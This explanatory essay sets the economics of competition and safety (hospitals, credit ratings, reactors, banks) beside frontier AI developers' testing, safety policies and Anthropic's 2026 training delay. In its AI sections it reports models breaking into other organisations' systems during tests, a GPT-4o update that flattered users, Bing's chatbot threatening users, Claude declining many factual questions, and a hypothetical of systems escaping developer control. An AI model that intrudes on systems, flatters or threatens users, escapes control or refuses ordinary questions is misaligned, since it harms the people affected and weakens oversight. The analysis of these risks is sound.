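Critics objected that people having heart attacks don't choose a hospital, because an ambulance takes them to one. Bevan and Skellern, reviewing the research in the *British Medical Journal*, questioned whether it supported government plans to extend competition. The reply to the critics is that heart-attack deaths reflect how well a hospital is run in general. Heart bypass surgery is a better test, because patients usually have time to choose. Microeconomic Insights' *Hospital competition and patient choice can improve healthcare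 quality* reports that once bypass patients had a choice, they responded more to differences in quality, and fewer died.

Most American studies of Medicare, the public insurance programme that pays hospitals fixed prices for older patients, find that patients in less concentrated hospital markets are less likely to die. Gautam Gowrisankaran and Robert Town found the opposite in the Los Angeles area. They suspected that Medicare paid too little for heart-attack care there, so hospitals had no reason to attract more heart-attack patients.

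### Car inspections and credit ratings

Hospital patients suffer if their care is poor, but in the next two cases the customer who pays gains when the seller does a worse job.

Drivers in New York State must have their cars tested for emissions at private garages, and state rules limit what the garages can charge. Drivers want their cars to pass, even if other people have to breathe the exhaust. In a 2013 study, Victor Bennett, Lamar Pierce and two colleagues examined 28 million tests at more than 11,000 garages. Garages with more competitors nearby passed considerably more cars. They were also more likely to lose a customer after failing the customer's car, which explains the pressure to pass cars.

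The garages' prices were restricted, as the hospitals' were after 2006, but more competition among garages led to a worse result. When garages can't undercut one another, leniency is one of the few ways they can compete.

Credit rating agencies assess how likely a company is to repay its debts. Investors rely on the ratings, but the company being assessed usually pays for them. Standard & Poor's and Moody's dominated the American business until Fitch, a smaller agency, expanded from the late 1990s. In a 2011 study of American corporate ratings from 1995 to 2006, Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn compared industries where Fitch gained more market share with those where it gained less. Where Fitch gained more, the two larger agencies gave higher ratings, and those ratings became worse at predicting default.

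Kee-Hong Bae, Jun-Koo Kang and Jin Wang disputed this in 2015, arguing that Fitch had grown in industries that differed in other ways. They found no link once they accounted for those differences.

Egan-Jones, a small agency that charges investors instead of the companies it rates, seems to have had the opposite effect. Han Xia found in 2014 that after Egan-Jones began covering a company, Standard & Poor's ratings of that company became more responsive to changes in risk. The comparison isn't perfect, because Egan-Jones chose which companies to cover, but it suggests that the effect of a new competitor depends on who pays it.

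### Reactors, proteins and banks

Around 2000, many American states opened electricity generation to competition, and utilities sold about half the country's nuclear reactors to independent companies. Regulated utilities could usually recover their costs from their customers, but the new owners had to sell power at the market price. Some politicians feared they would spend less on safety.

In a 2014 study, Catherine Hausman compared nuclear reactors that were sold with those that weren't, using data on unplanned shutdowns, fires, regulatory enforcement and workers' exposure to radiation. Safety did not deteriorate after the sales, and on some measures it improved. The sold reactors also ran more of the time. A reactor earns nothing while it is shut down, so an owner selling electricity at the market price had a stronger reason to prevent the faults that cause shutdowns. Federal inspectors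 continued to work at every plant.

The sales also concentrated ownership of reactors among a few large companies that specialised in running them. Because competition to sell electricity increased at the same time, the study can't fully separate the effects of the two changes.

Scientists compete without setting prices. In *Race to the Bottom*, Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein studied biologists who work out the three-dimensional structures of proteins and deposit them in a public database, which records objective measures of each structure's quality. Hill and Stein estimated how important each protein looked before anyone had solved its structure. Proteins that looked more important attracted more teams, which finished faster and produced lower-quality structures.

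The pattern was weaker among groups whose funding and careers depended less on publishing first. Important proteins might be harder to solve, but difficulty alone would not explain this difference. Rewarding speed can therefore lower quality, even when the losers still get a good share of the credit. Hill and Stein found in a separate study that teams beaten to a structure received roughly a fifth fewer citations than the winners.

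Of these industries, banking is the one economists have studied longest and agree about least. Michael Keeley argued in 1990 that a bank with little competition has a valuable business to lose, so it avoids risks that might bankrupt it. When American states relaxed restrictions on competition, banks' businesses lost value, and banks with less valuable businesses held less capital and took more risk. Deposit insurance makes this worse because the owners keep the gains from a gamble while the insurer covers much of the loss.

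But Jith Jayaratne and Philip Strahan found in 1998 that banks' loan losses fell sharply after states let them open branches more freely, probably because better banks took business from worse ones. John Boyd and Gianni De Nicoló argued in 2005 that a bank with market power charges borrowers more, which can push the borrowers into riskier projects. In 2016, Diana Zigraiova and Tomas Havranek combined 598 estimates from 31 studies and found almost no relationship, on average, between bank competition and stability.

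### Does one rule explain the results?

One possible rule is that competition improves safety when customers can see a hazard and would suffer from it themselves, and sellers can't compete on price. It would reduce safety when the hazard is hidden or falls on other people, especially if sellers can cut prices.

| Case | Who could see the hazard | Who bore it | Could price fall? | Safety or quality with more competition |
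|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals, 1990s | Hospitals, but hardly any buyers | Patients | Yes | Worse |
| Hospitals after 2006 | Patients and doctors, in part | Patients | No | Better |
| Emissions tests | Garages | The public | Little | Worse |
| Credit ratings | Agencies and the companies they rated | Investors | Yes | Worse, but disputed |
| Nuclear reactors | Owners and inspectors | Owners, workers and neighbours | Yes | No worse, partly better |
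| Protein structures | Other scientists | Other scientists | No price | Worse |
| Banks | Banks, and supervisors in part | Owners, insurers and taxpayers | Yes | Mixed |

The rule fits the first four cases, if Becker and Milbourn are right about ratings. It fails for reactors, where competition should have done harm because electricity buyers can't judge safety and an accident would hurt neighbours. It also fails for proteins, because other scientists care about their quality and can check it. The rule can be made to fit both cases by adding that shutdowns cost reactor owners money and that scientists gain by being first. But three yes-or-no features can combine in eight ways, and there are only seven cases, so with a few such additions, someone who already knew the results could make a rule fit almost any set of them.

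Comparisons are more convincing when only one feature changes. In the 1990s, the same hospitals under the same pricing rules cut waiting times, but more of their heart-attack patients died, which suggests that it matters how visible each outcome is. Propper and colleagues had also drawn on earlier theory predicting that competition could lower quality if buyers had poor information about it. The comparison of ratings agencies suggests that it matters who pays, since a rival paid by investors seems to have improved ratings, while a rival paid by companies may have made them worse.

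Hospitals' results reversed when the government fixed prices, as theory had predicted. But this evidence about price is weaker than it first appears, because patients also gained more choice and better information at the same time, and nobody can tell how much each change contributed. New York's garages show that restricting prices makes firms compete harder on whatever their customers want. That may be safer surgery or a false certificate, so restricting prices doesn't by itself protect outsiders.

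### Harms that are rare and very large

OHE (2014) notes that researchers study heart-attack deaths partly because there are so many of them. The average hospital in the study by Gaynor and colleagues admitted 361 heart-attack patients a year, about 48 of whom died. In a market with an index 10 per cent lower, each hospital would have had about one fewer death a year. Detecting such a small effect requires data on many hospitals and thousands of deaths. A later study of the same reform, *Heterogeneous effects of patient choice and hospital competition on mortality* (Moscelli, Gravelle and colleagues, 2018), used records of 288,279 heart-attack patients.

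Nuclear meltdowns are too rare to study in this way. Fifty reactors running for ten years give 500 reactor-years. If none of them melts down, the annual risk for each reactor could still be as high as 0.6 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. If the risk before the sales was one in 10,000 a year, competition could have multiplied it by 60 and there might still have been no meltdowns.

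Hausman therefore had to use smaller events that can lead to a meltdown, such as fires and unplanned shutdowns. These are useful for judging the risk of a meltdown only if the same precautions prevent both small faults and large accidents, and sometimes different precautions are needed. On 20 April 2010, managers were aboard the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico to celebrate seven years without an injury that kept a worker off the job. The rig exploded that evening, killing 11 people.

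Rare hazards are also harder for customers to see. A product with a one in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster each year will probably have a perfect record for decades, even if its maker is careless. Its buyers can then judge safety about as poorly as buyers of hospital care could in the 1990s, when competition was associated with more deaths. This is a reason to expect competing firms to neglect rare hazards, though it is an inference from evidence about common ones.

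Several of the better results also depended on repetition. Patients could avoid a hospital after others had died there, and reactor owners could learn from each shutdown. If a single accident killed most of the people affected, there would be no later customers to warn and no second attempt. Even a firm that would only go bankrupt has little reason to prevent damage beyond the value of its assets.

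Banking crises are the nearest thing in this research to a rare, very large harm. In a 2006 study of 69 countries and 47 crises from 1980 to 1997, Thorsten Beck, Asli Demirgüç-Kunt and Ross Levine found that crises were less likely in countries where a few banks held most of the assets. But crises were also less likely where the rules made it easier for new banks to enter and compete. Even with dozens of crises to study, whether competition seemed to raise or lower the risk depended on whether it was measured by the number of large banks or by the openness of the market.

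## How AI developers have behaved under competition

Economists can study dozens of banking crises, but no AI developer has yet caused a disaster on that scale. It is easier to study developers' everyday conduct, including how long they test a model, what they publish about it and whether they ever hold it back. The pressure on developers varies because some layers of the AI market are much more competitive than others.

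### Chips, clouds, models and applications

The bottom layer is chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) uses them to make nearly all advanced AI chips. Nvidia, which designs most of those chips, reported data-centre sales of about $194 billion for the year to January 2026. Its nearest rival, AMD, reported about $17 billion for 2025. These figures leave out the chips that Google and Amazon design for their own data centres, so they somewhat overstate Nvidia's dominance.

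Cloud companies buy the chips and rent out computing power. In July 2025 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority found that Amazon and Microsoft each had 30 to 40 per cent of British spending on cloud infrastructure, and that fewer than 1 per cent of customers switched provider each year. Those two shares alone add between 1,800 and 3,200 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index.

Frontier developers, which train models at or near the highest capability so far, are in a much less comfortable position. None of the leading three, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, has stayed ahead for long, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. OpenAI cut its prices by 80 per cent in July 2026, and Anthropic cut the price of its Claude Opus models by 20 per cent in September. Morningstar, a research firm, calculates that the price of processing text with AI has fallen by 97 per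 cent since the end of 2024.

There are no official figures for developers' market shares, and unofficial ones depend on what is counted. On Vercel, a platform for building applications, open-weight models processed more than half of the text in August 2026, while Anthropic received nearly two-thirds of the money. A share that large would by itself put the concentration index above 4,000. But Anthropic was cutting its prices, so its high share of spending had not given it much market power.

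In the top layer, thousands of companies build applications such as coding assistants and customer-service tools on other companies' models. The model developers also compete directly with these companies. In June 2025 Anthropic sharply reduced the coding tool Windsurf's access to its Claude models amid reports that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said it would be odd for Anthropic to be selling Claude to OpenAI.

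The market for models is more competitive than the markets for chips or cloud computing, mainly because customers can switch more easily. Application makers can often change models by editing a few lines of code, whereas moving a company's data to another cloud is slow and expensive. Chip factories and data centres also take years to build, but a new model developer can rent the computing power it needs, and cloud companies will often help to pay for it.

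A January 2025 staff report by the US Federal Trade Commission examined investments by Microsoft in OpenAI and by Amazon and Google in Anthropic. It found that the developers had to spend much of the money on their investors' cloud services, and that the investors could get access to sensitive technical and business information.

Anthropic's prospectus for its stock-market listing, filed in October 2026, shows how large these ties have become. The table combines amounts reported in Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Anthropic Files Its S-1* and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*.

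| Supplier of computing power | Anthropic's commitment | Supplier's other interests |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | Sells the rival Grok models |
| Google | $111 billion | Owns part of Anthropic, resells Claude, sells the rival Gemini models |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | Owns part of Anthropic, resells Claude, sells its own models |
| Nscale and Lambda | Up to $86 billion | Specialist cloud companies |
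| Microsoft | $31 billion | Owns part of both Anthropic and OpenAI |

NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic warned investors that the cloud providers supplying it might favour their own models in pricing, placement or access to computing power. Wheeler's *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (2026) adds that a crash in the industry could let dominant firms absorb their rivals. So far, though, the cloud companies have mostly increased competition among developers by financing several of them.

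This arrangement makes it expensive for a developer to slow down. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic must pay for most of its computing power whatever happens, while its customers can leave at any time. More than 80 per cent of its revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old. If it released nothing for six months, all its models would be as old as those that now bring in less than a fifth of its revenue.

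Anthropic could still survive a slow year. It had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments in June 2026, and its listing raised another $81 billion. If it slowed down, it would risk falling behind its competitors.

### Shorter tests and late reports

OpenAI spent about six months testing and adjusting GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. In May 2024 it compressed the safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a launch date, according to employees who spoke to the *Washington Post*. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that some testers of OpenAI's next major model, o3, had less than a week. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of that model's dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months.

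OpenAI replied that it had automated many of its tests and so needed less time. It was also releasing models much more often, and each was a smaller step from the one before, so the shorter testing wasn't necessarily worse. But the timing is consistent with competitive pressure, since GPT-4 had no close competitor when it was released and the later models had several.

OpenAI has acknowledged that it gave too little weight to warnings before it updated GPT-4o in April 2025. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but users in a trial seemed to like the update, so OpenAI released it. The new version flattered users and encouraged their doubts and impulses, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. The economic models of product safety predict this outcome when customers can see what pleases them but not what may harm them.

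Other developers released models without first publishing safety reports. Google had promised the White House in 2023 that it would publish such reports for significant new models. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025, calling the release experimental, and published a short report three weeks later. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1 that April, saying it was not a frontier model.

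xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and now part of SpaceX, was later still. In February 2025 it published a draft safety policy and promised a final version within three months. It missed that deadline, released Grok 4 in July without a safety report, and published both documents on 20 August. Since January 2026 a Californian law has required large frontier developers to publish a safety policy, and a report with each new frontier model. This is a common rule, so a company that obeys it no longer falls behind rivals that would rather publish nothing.

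### Safety policies that depend on rivals

In 2023, AI developers began publishing policies that describe which dangerous capabilities they will test for and what safeguards they will require if they find them. Several of these policies also cover what happens if a rival is less careful.

| Date | Company | When it might relax or withhold safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic | In an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state rushing towards catastrophe |
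| October 2024 | Anthropic | If another developer reaches a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards |
| February 2025 | Google DeepMind | If other developers don't adopt similar protections |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |

Under its clause, OpenAI would relax its safeguards only after confirming that the risk had changed, announcing the adjustment publicly, and judging that this would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. It also promised to remain more protective than the rival. Anthropic said that it would acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

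Anthropic justified its 2024 clause by arguing that if a rival had already created the danger, its own models would add little to it. That is reasonable for some kinds of misuse, since a terrorist who can get instructions from one unprotected model gains little from a second. But it is a poor argument about accidents. If each of two systems has an independent 10 per cent chance of escaping its developer's control, the chance that at least one will escape is 19 per cent.

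On 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security standard that the model would have to meet. The standard no longer covered theft by employees who already had access to the systems that handle a model's weights (its trained parameters). Anthropic then applied that standard and stronger safeguards against biological misuse to Opus 4 as a precaution, before it had established that the model needed them.

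The largest change came on 24 February 2026, when version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dropped the commitment in earlier versions to pause if the company could not make a model safe enough. The new version replaced it with published goals, regular risk reports, and a separate list of recommendations for the whole industry. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* quotes Kaplan's explanation to *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic also argued that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace. In 2015, Scott Alexander had used much the same reasoning to argue against OpenAI's openness.

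An appendix to the new policy contains "Commitments Related to Competitors". *TIME* reported that Anthropic had promised to match or surpass its rivals' safety efforts, and to delay development if it was leading the race and considered the risk of catastrophe significant. A promise to slow down only when ahead is close to what Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts, because the leader in that model can be only as safe as its lead allows.

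Critics pointed out that Anthropic raised $30 billion in the same month. The timing is weak evidence that competition mattered, since the company raised money in most years, but Kaplan's explanation is direct evidence. Anthropic had also always reserved the right to revise the policy. The policy's July 2026 edition lists nine versions since September 2023, five of them from 2026. Revisions can strengthen or weaken a policy, but outsiders can't rely much on a promise that the company can rewrite within weeks.

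### Rivals copying and checking one another

Competition has also spread some precautions. Anthropic published its safety policy in September 2023, OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this process a "Race to the Top" and explains how he thinks it works. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then nearly always become more interested in it.

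Amodei is describing his own company's influence, and governments were also pressing companies to publish safety policies. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised the British and South Korean governments that they would do so. The clauses about less careful rivals also appeared at one company after another, so companies may copy each other's exemptions as readily as their precautions.

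A more recent case involves embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with roughly an employee's access and check whether it does what it claims. Anthropic committed to them in September 2026, and OpenAI later announced that it would allow them in some form, as Mowshowitz notes in *AI #197*. But between the two announcements, the White House recommended similar steps to the whole industry, so it is hard to tell how much OpenAI was responding to Anthropic.

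In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models and published the results. OpenAI found that Claude models declined to answer up to 70 per cent of questions in one test of factual accuracy, while its own models answered more but made more mistakes. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated more readily with harmful requests than Claude did. Each company published a comparison that a competitor could use against it, even though Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's ordinary commercial access to Claude that August for allegedly breaking its terms.

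Developers also use safety as a selling point. Anthropic told investors that failing to manage safety risks could damage its brand and business. Business customers have good reason to pay for a model that doesn't leak their data or delete their files, but much less reason to pay for safeguards against biological weapons, which mostly protect other people. The commercial motive therefore applies to only some of the safety measures a developer might take.

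David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, alleged in October 2025 that Anthropic was using fear to win regulation that would benefit it. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, replied that Anthropic's leaders were sincere. He also quoted the commentator Liron Shapira, who accepted their sincerity but thought that by building AI they made it seem acceptable for anyone to. Sincere executives can still benefit from a rule that burdens smaller rivals, so the rule has to be judged by its effects.

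Some developers have held back a model or stopped training one. In February 2025, Anthropic's safety staff worried that Claude 3.7 Sonnet might help someone make biological weapons. Rivals were about to release models, and Anthropic was closing a funding round that valued it at more than $61 billion. Amodei still ordered more tests, according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. After nearly a week, the testers concluded the model was less capable than they had feared, and Anthropic released it. In 2026, Anthropic also restricted access to a more dangerous model, Claude Mythos Preview, for several months.

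OpenAI paused training in July 2026 after its models, during a test, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sam Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" (Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026)). The pause lasted two weeks (Kahn, 2026). In September OpenAI halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised concerns.

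Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that such slowdowns were a good first step but too ad hoc, and that the industry needed pacing that outsiders could predict and verify. OpenAI paused its training after an accident that had embarrassed the company, so the pause is better evidence that developers respond to public failures than that they act before failures happen.

### Anthropic's training delay

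On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, or how well its behaviour matches human values and intentions. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January (Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*).

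Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work, and it is now moving more than 100 others. According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, the company has fixed more than 18,000 security faults in its own systems and built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. It will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research to make later models more capable.

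Amodei called six weeks "very substantial in a race." The leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, a six-week delay could erase nearly half its lead.

The delay has a much smaller effect on when dangerous AI arrives. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The estimate is low partly because Anthropic's other research continues, including work on how to train the delayed model and on improving existing ones.

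Lifland expects the 14-day wait to have a larger effect. If Anthropic kept to it throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, full automation of that research would come about two weeks later, and full automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. Amodei wants the law to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days. Lifland projects that this would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

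Gould and Bostock (2026) reached similar results for superintelligence in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. They expect a 14-day wait to delay superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is limited because researchers keep using the previous model during the wait, and that model is only slightly worse. Amodei had argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, but even a 126-day delay is much shorter than that. The waiting-period estimates all come from versions of one forecasting model, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

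Outsiders also can't easily check the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see training begin. It adds that the October prospectus had already disclosed a recent delay of more than a month to protect the weights. A false statement in a prospectus can bring lawsuits, so Anthropic probably did postpone something. But Anthropic disclosed the delay as a risk to investors before presenting it as an example to the industry.

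Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. But funds that track the MSCI indexes had to buy the shares that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

The decision does count against the simplest version of the race account, in which no developer slows down unless its rivals do. In June Anthropic had proposed a slowdown if the other leading laboratories verifiably joined (Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*). Mowshowitz concluded from the October prospectus that Anthropic would not pace development alone. Five weeks later the company announced a small step on its own, while still asking for a common rule on larger steps.

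### Similar pressure, different conduct

Competition alone would lead developers in similar positions to behave alike. In 2026, four AI developers disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. The table draws on KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

| Company | Disclosed | How the incident came to light |
|---|---|---|
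| OpenAI | 21 July | Hugging Face had detected the intrusion a week earlier |
| Anthropic | 30 July | Staff reviewed 141,000 test runs and found three break-ins |
| Meta | 5 August | Meta blamed a misconfigured test run by an outside security company |
| Google | 18 September | The *Wall Street Journal* had asked about break-ins that happened in May |

Anthropic searched for incidents and reported what it found, though it did not name the victims and had OpenAI's example to follow. Google disclosed its incidents about four months after they happened, following questions from a journalist. If financial pressure were the main cause of secrecy, Google should have been more open than Anthropic, because Google has advertising and cloud businesses to support it, while Anthropic gets nearly all its revenue from AI.

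xAI and Anthropic make another useful pair. Both began as challengers to OpenAI and needed to raise billions of dollars from investors. Anthropic published the industry's first safety policy of this kind, while xAI missed its own deadline for one. The views of founders and staff probably account for much of the difference. xAI was also younger and further behind, and some race models predict that a developer in that position will take more risks.

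In the summer of 2025, the Future of Life Institute graded developers on their preparations for AI that could threaten humanity's survival. Anthropic got a D, Google DeepMind a D minus, and OpenAI, Meta, xAI and the Chinese companies Zhipu AI and DeepSeek all got an F (scores reproduced in Grey and Segerie, 2025, *The AI Risk Spectrum*). Competition could explain the low scores. Another explanation is that nobody yet knows how to control such systems, in which case a developer without rivals might have scored badly too.

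Jacob Coxon, who had worked on pretraining at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" (State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026)). He thought this mattered more than the differences between them. This evidence suggests that competition limits how far any developer will slow down, and that a company's leaders and staff decide how cautious it is within that limit.

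A proper test of how competition affects AI developers would need a frontier developer with no rivals, and there has never been one. OpenAI came closest around the launch of GPT-4, when it had a clear technical lead and tested the model for six months. But competition still affected the model's release. Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, wanted to challenge Google and was already using GPT-4 in its Bing search engine five weeks before OpenAI announced the model. Bing's chatbot soon threatened some of its users.

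The evidence also depends heavily on what companies and their employees reveal. Testing times are public mainly because employees talked to newspapers, and a developer that cancelled a dangerous model without announcing it would leave no public record. Disclosure can also make a careful company look worse than a careless one. Anthropic found its three break-ins by checking 141,000 test runs, and a developer that didn't check its runs would have had no break-ins to report.

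## Wide access to dangerous capabilities: arguments and observations

Only a few companies can train a frontier AI model, but far more people can use one, and the diffusion claim is mainly about those users. It starts from a simple calculation that also applies to nuclear weapons and biology.

### The argument from numbers

Suppose that each of *n* people or organisations has a probability *p* of causing a disaster, and that they act independently. Each avoids disaster with probability 1 − p, so all of them avoid it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one disaster is therefore

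1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each actor independently has a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster, the chance that at least one does is 4.9 per cent with five actors and 63 per cent with 100.

Extra users add less risk if their failures are linked. Suppose a new technology has a 90 per cent chance of being harmless in anyone's hands and a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous, in which case each user has a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster. Each user's overall risk is still 1 per cent, but the total risk can't exceed 10 per cent, however many users there are. If the failures are perfectly linked, so that either everyone fails or nobody does, extra users add no risk.

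| Actors | Independent risks | Partly linked risks | Perfectly linked risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 4.1% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 1% |

Linked risks bunch disasters together, so there are usually none and occasionally a great many. The average number stays the same, since 100 actors cause one disaster on average in every column. Bunching is an improvement if a single disaster would kill everyone, because later ones would make no difference. If each disaster destroys one city, the expected loss is the same.

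AI accidents may well be correlated, because developers train similar models in similar ways and a hidden fault in the method could affect them all. Deliberate attacks are probably closer to independent, since people who want to kill strangers have many different motives.

The formula also assumes that everyone is equally dangerous, but risk can depend more on who has access than on how many people do. If 100 licensed laboratories each have a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a disaster, the total risk is 9.5 per cent. One careless newcomer with a 20 per cent chance raises it to 28 per cent, adding nearly twice as much risk as the other 100 together.

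### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions and grey ones are mixed blessings. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity hasn't drawn one yet, which he attributes to luck.

Bostrom's main example is a world in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. A real one needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce, and only nine states have nuclear weapons. In Bostrom's scenario, Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, would have had to persuade his colleagues not to publish. Few would have listened unless he told them why, which would have spread the secret. Once it was out, governments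 could hardly have confiscated all the world's glass and metal.

Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological progress will eventually make devastation extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing crimes, no authority can reliably make states cooperate, and people have a wide range of motives. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a halving of world output for more than a decade. He regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

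The range of motives matters because a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. If they make up one in a million of the world's 8 billion people, there are 8,000 of them. Persuading half of them to give up that aim would help little. Suppose the number of attackers a future technology would need to devastate civilisation is unknown and could be anywhere from one to a million, with each tenfold range equally likely. Halving the number of willing attackers then prevents devastation only if the number needed is between 4,000 and 8,000, which has a probability of about 5 per cent.

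Limiting access would not protect against every black ball. Bostrom also considers weapons that give an overwhelming advantage to whichever state strikes first, which would be dangerous even if only two states had them. Millions of ordinary people could also be tempted to use a technology in ways that each do slight damage but together cause a catastrophe, as might happen if global warming were more severe. A technology's inventors could also destroy the world by accident the first time they used it.

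The economist Robin Hanson replied in "Vulnerable World Hypothesis", a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, that he had yet to see a data series showing that small groups were becoming more destructive, whether with guns, germs or computers. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo supports his doubts. It had plenty of money and trained scientists, but its 1995 nerve-gas attack on the Tokyo subway killed just over a dozen people, and its earlier attempts to spread anthrax failed. But a past trend can't rule out a sudden discovery. Nobody in 1930 could have predicted the atomic bomb from a graph of deaths caused by explosives.

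### The unilateralist's curse

Wide access can cause harm even if everyone means well. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group in which any member can launch a project that affects everybody. Each member wants to launch it only if it would do more good than harm, but their estimates differ. The most optimistic member therefore decides for the whole group, and is also the most likely to have overestimated the benefits.

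For example, suppose a project's true value is −1, so it should not go ahead. Each person's estimate is the true value plus a random error, which follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Each person therefore has a 16 per cent chance of wrongly thinking the project worthwhile. If *N* people judge it independently and any one of them can start it alone, it goes ahead with probability 1 − 0.84ᴺ.

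| People who can act alone | Chance that the harmful project goes ahead |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 5 | 58% |
| 10 | 82% |
| 20 | 97% |

This is the argument from numbers, applied to honest mistakes instead of disasters. The problem can arise without a race or a selfish motive, so removing the reward for coming first would not solve it.

If five people vote and accept the majority's decision, the harmful project goes ahead only 3 per cent of the time, while a project worth +1 goes ahead 97 per cent of the time. Giving everyone a veto blocks too many good projects. The project worth +1 then needs five favourable estimates and goes ahead only 42 per cent of the time. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block a resolution.

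People who can't consult one another can instead require a margin of safety before acting. If projects are worth nothing on average, and their values vary as much as the errors in people's estimates, each of two people should act only when their own estimate is more than 0.54 standard deviations above zero. With four people, the threshold rises to 1.

In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to suspend research that combined DNA from different organisms. The moratorium held until February 1975, when a conference at Asilomar, California, set safety guidelines. There was no such coordination in Australia in 1859, when a landowner named Thomas Austin imported a couple of dozen rabbits for hunting. Many other people could have released rabbits but hadn't. Austin's rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

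However, history does not clearly support a rule against acting alone. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. Bostrom and colleagues concede that much of what people now call progress came from dissidents whom a vote would have stopped. They answer that failures may be less memorable than successes, and that past societies may have been too deferential for other reasons. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* makes the point about dissidents its main argument. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* adds that the curse doesn't affect people who allow for it.

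The danger of wide access depends largely on whether anyone can undo the action. A scientist who publishes a false theory can be refuted, so letting too many people publish does little harm. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, just as nobody could recall Austin's rabbits. If five companies have equally capable models and one decides that release would do more good than harm, the capability becomes widely available even if the other four decide against release.

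### Defenders, secrecy and the black market

Wider access also creates more defenders. Suppose 100 attackers each have a 1 per cent chance of exploiting a weakness in a widely used program, while 100 defenders each have a 5 per cent chance of finding and fixing it first. The chance that every defender misses it is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6 per cent, so the risk of a successful attack falls from 63 per cent to about 0.4 per cent.

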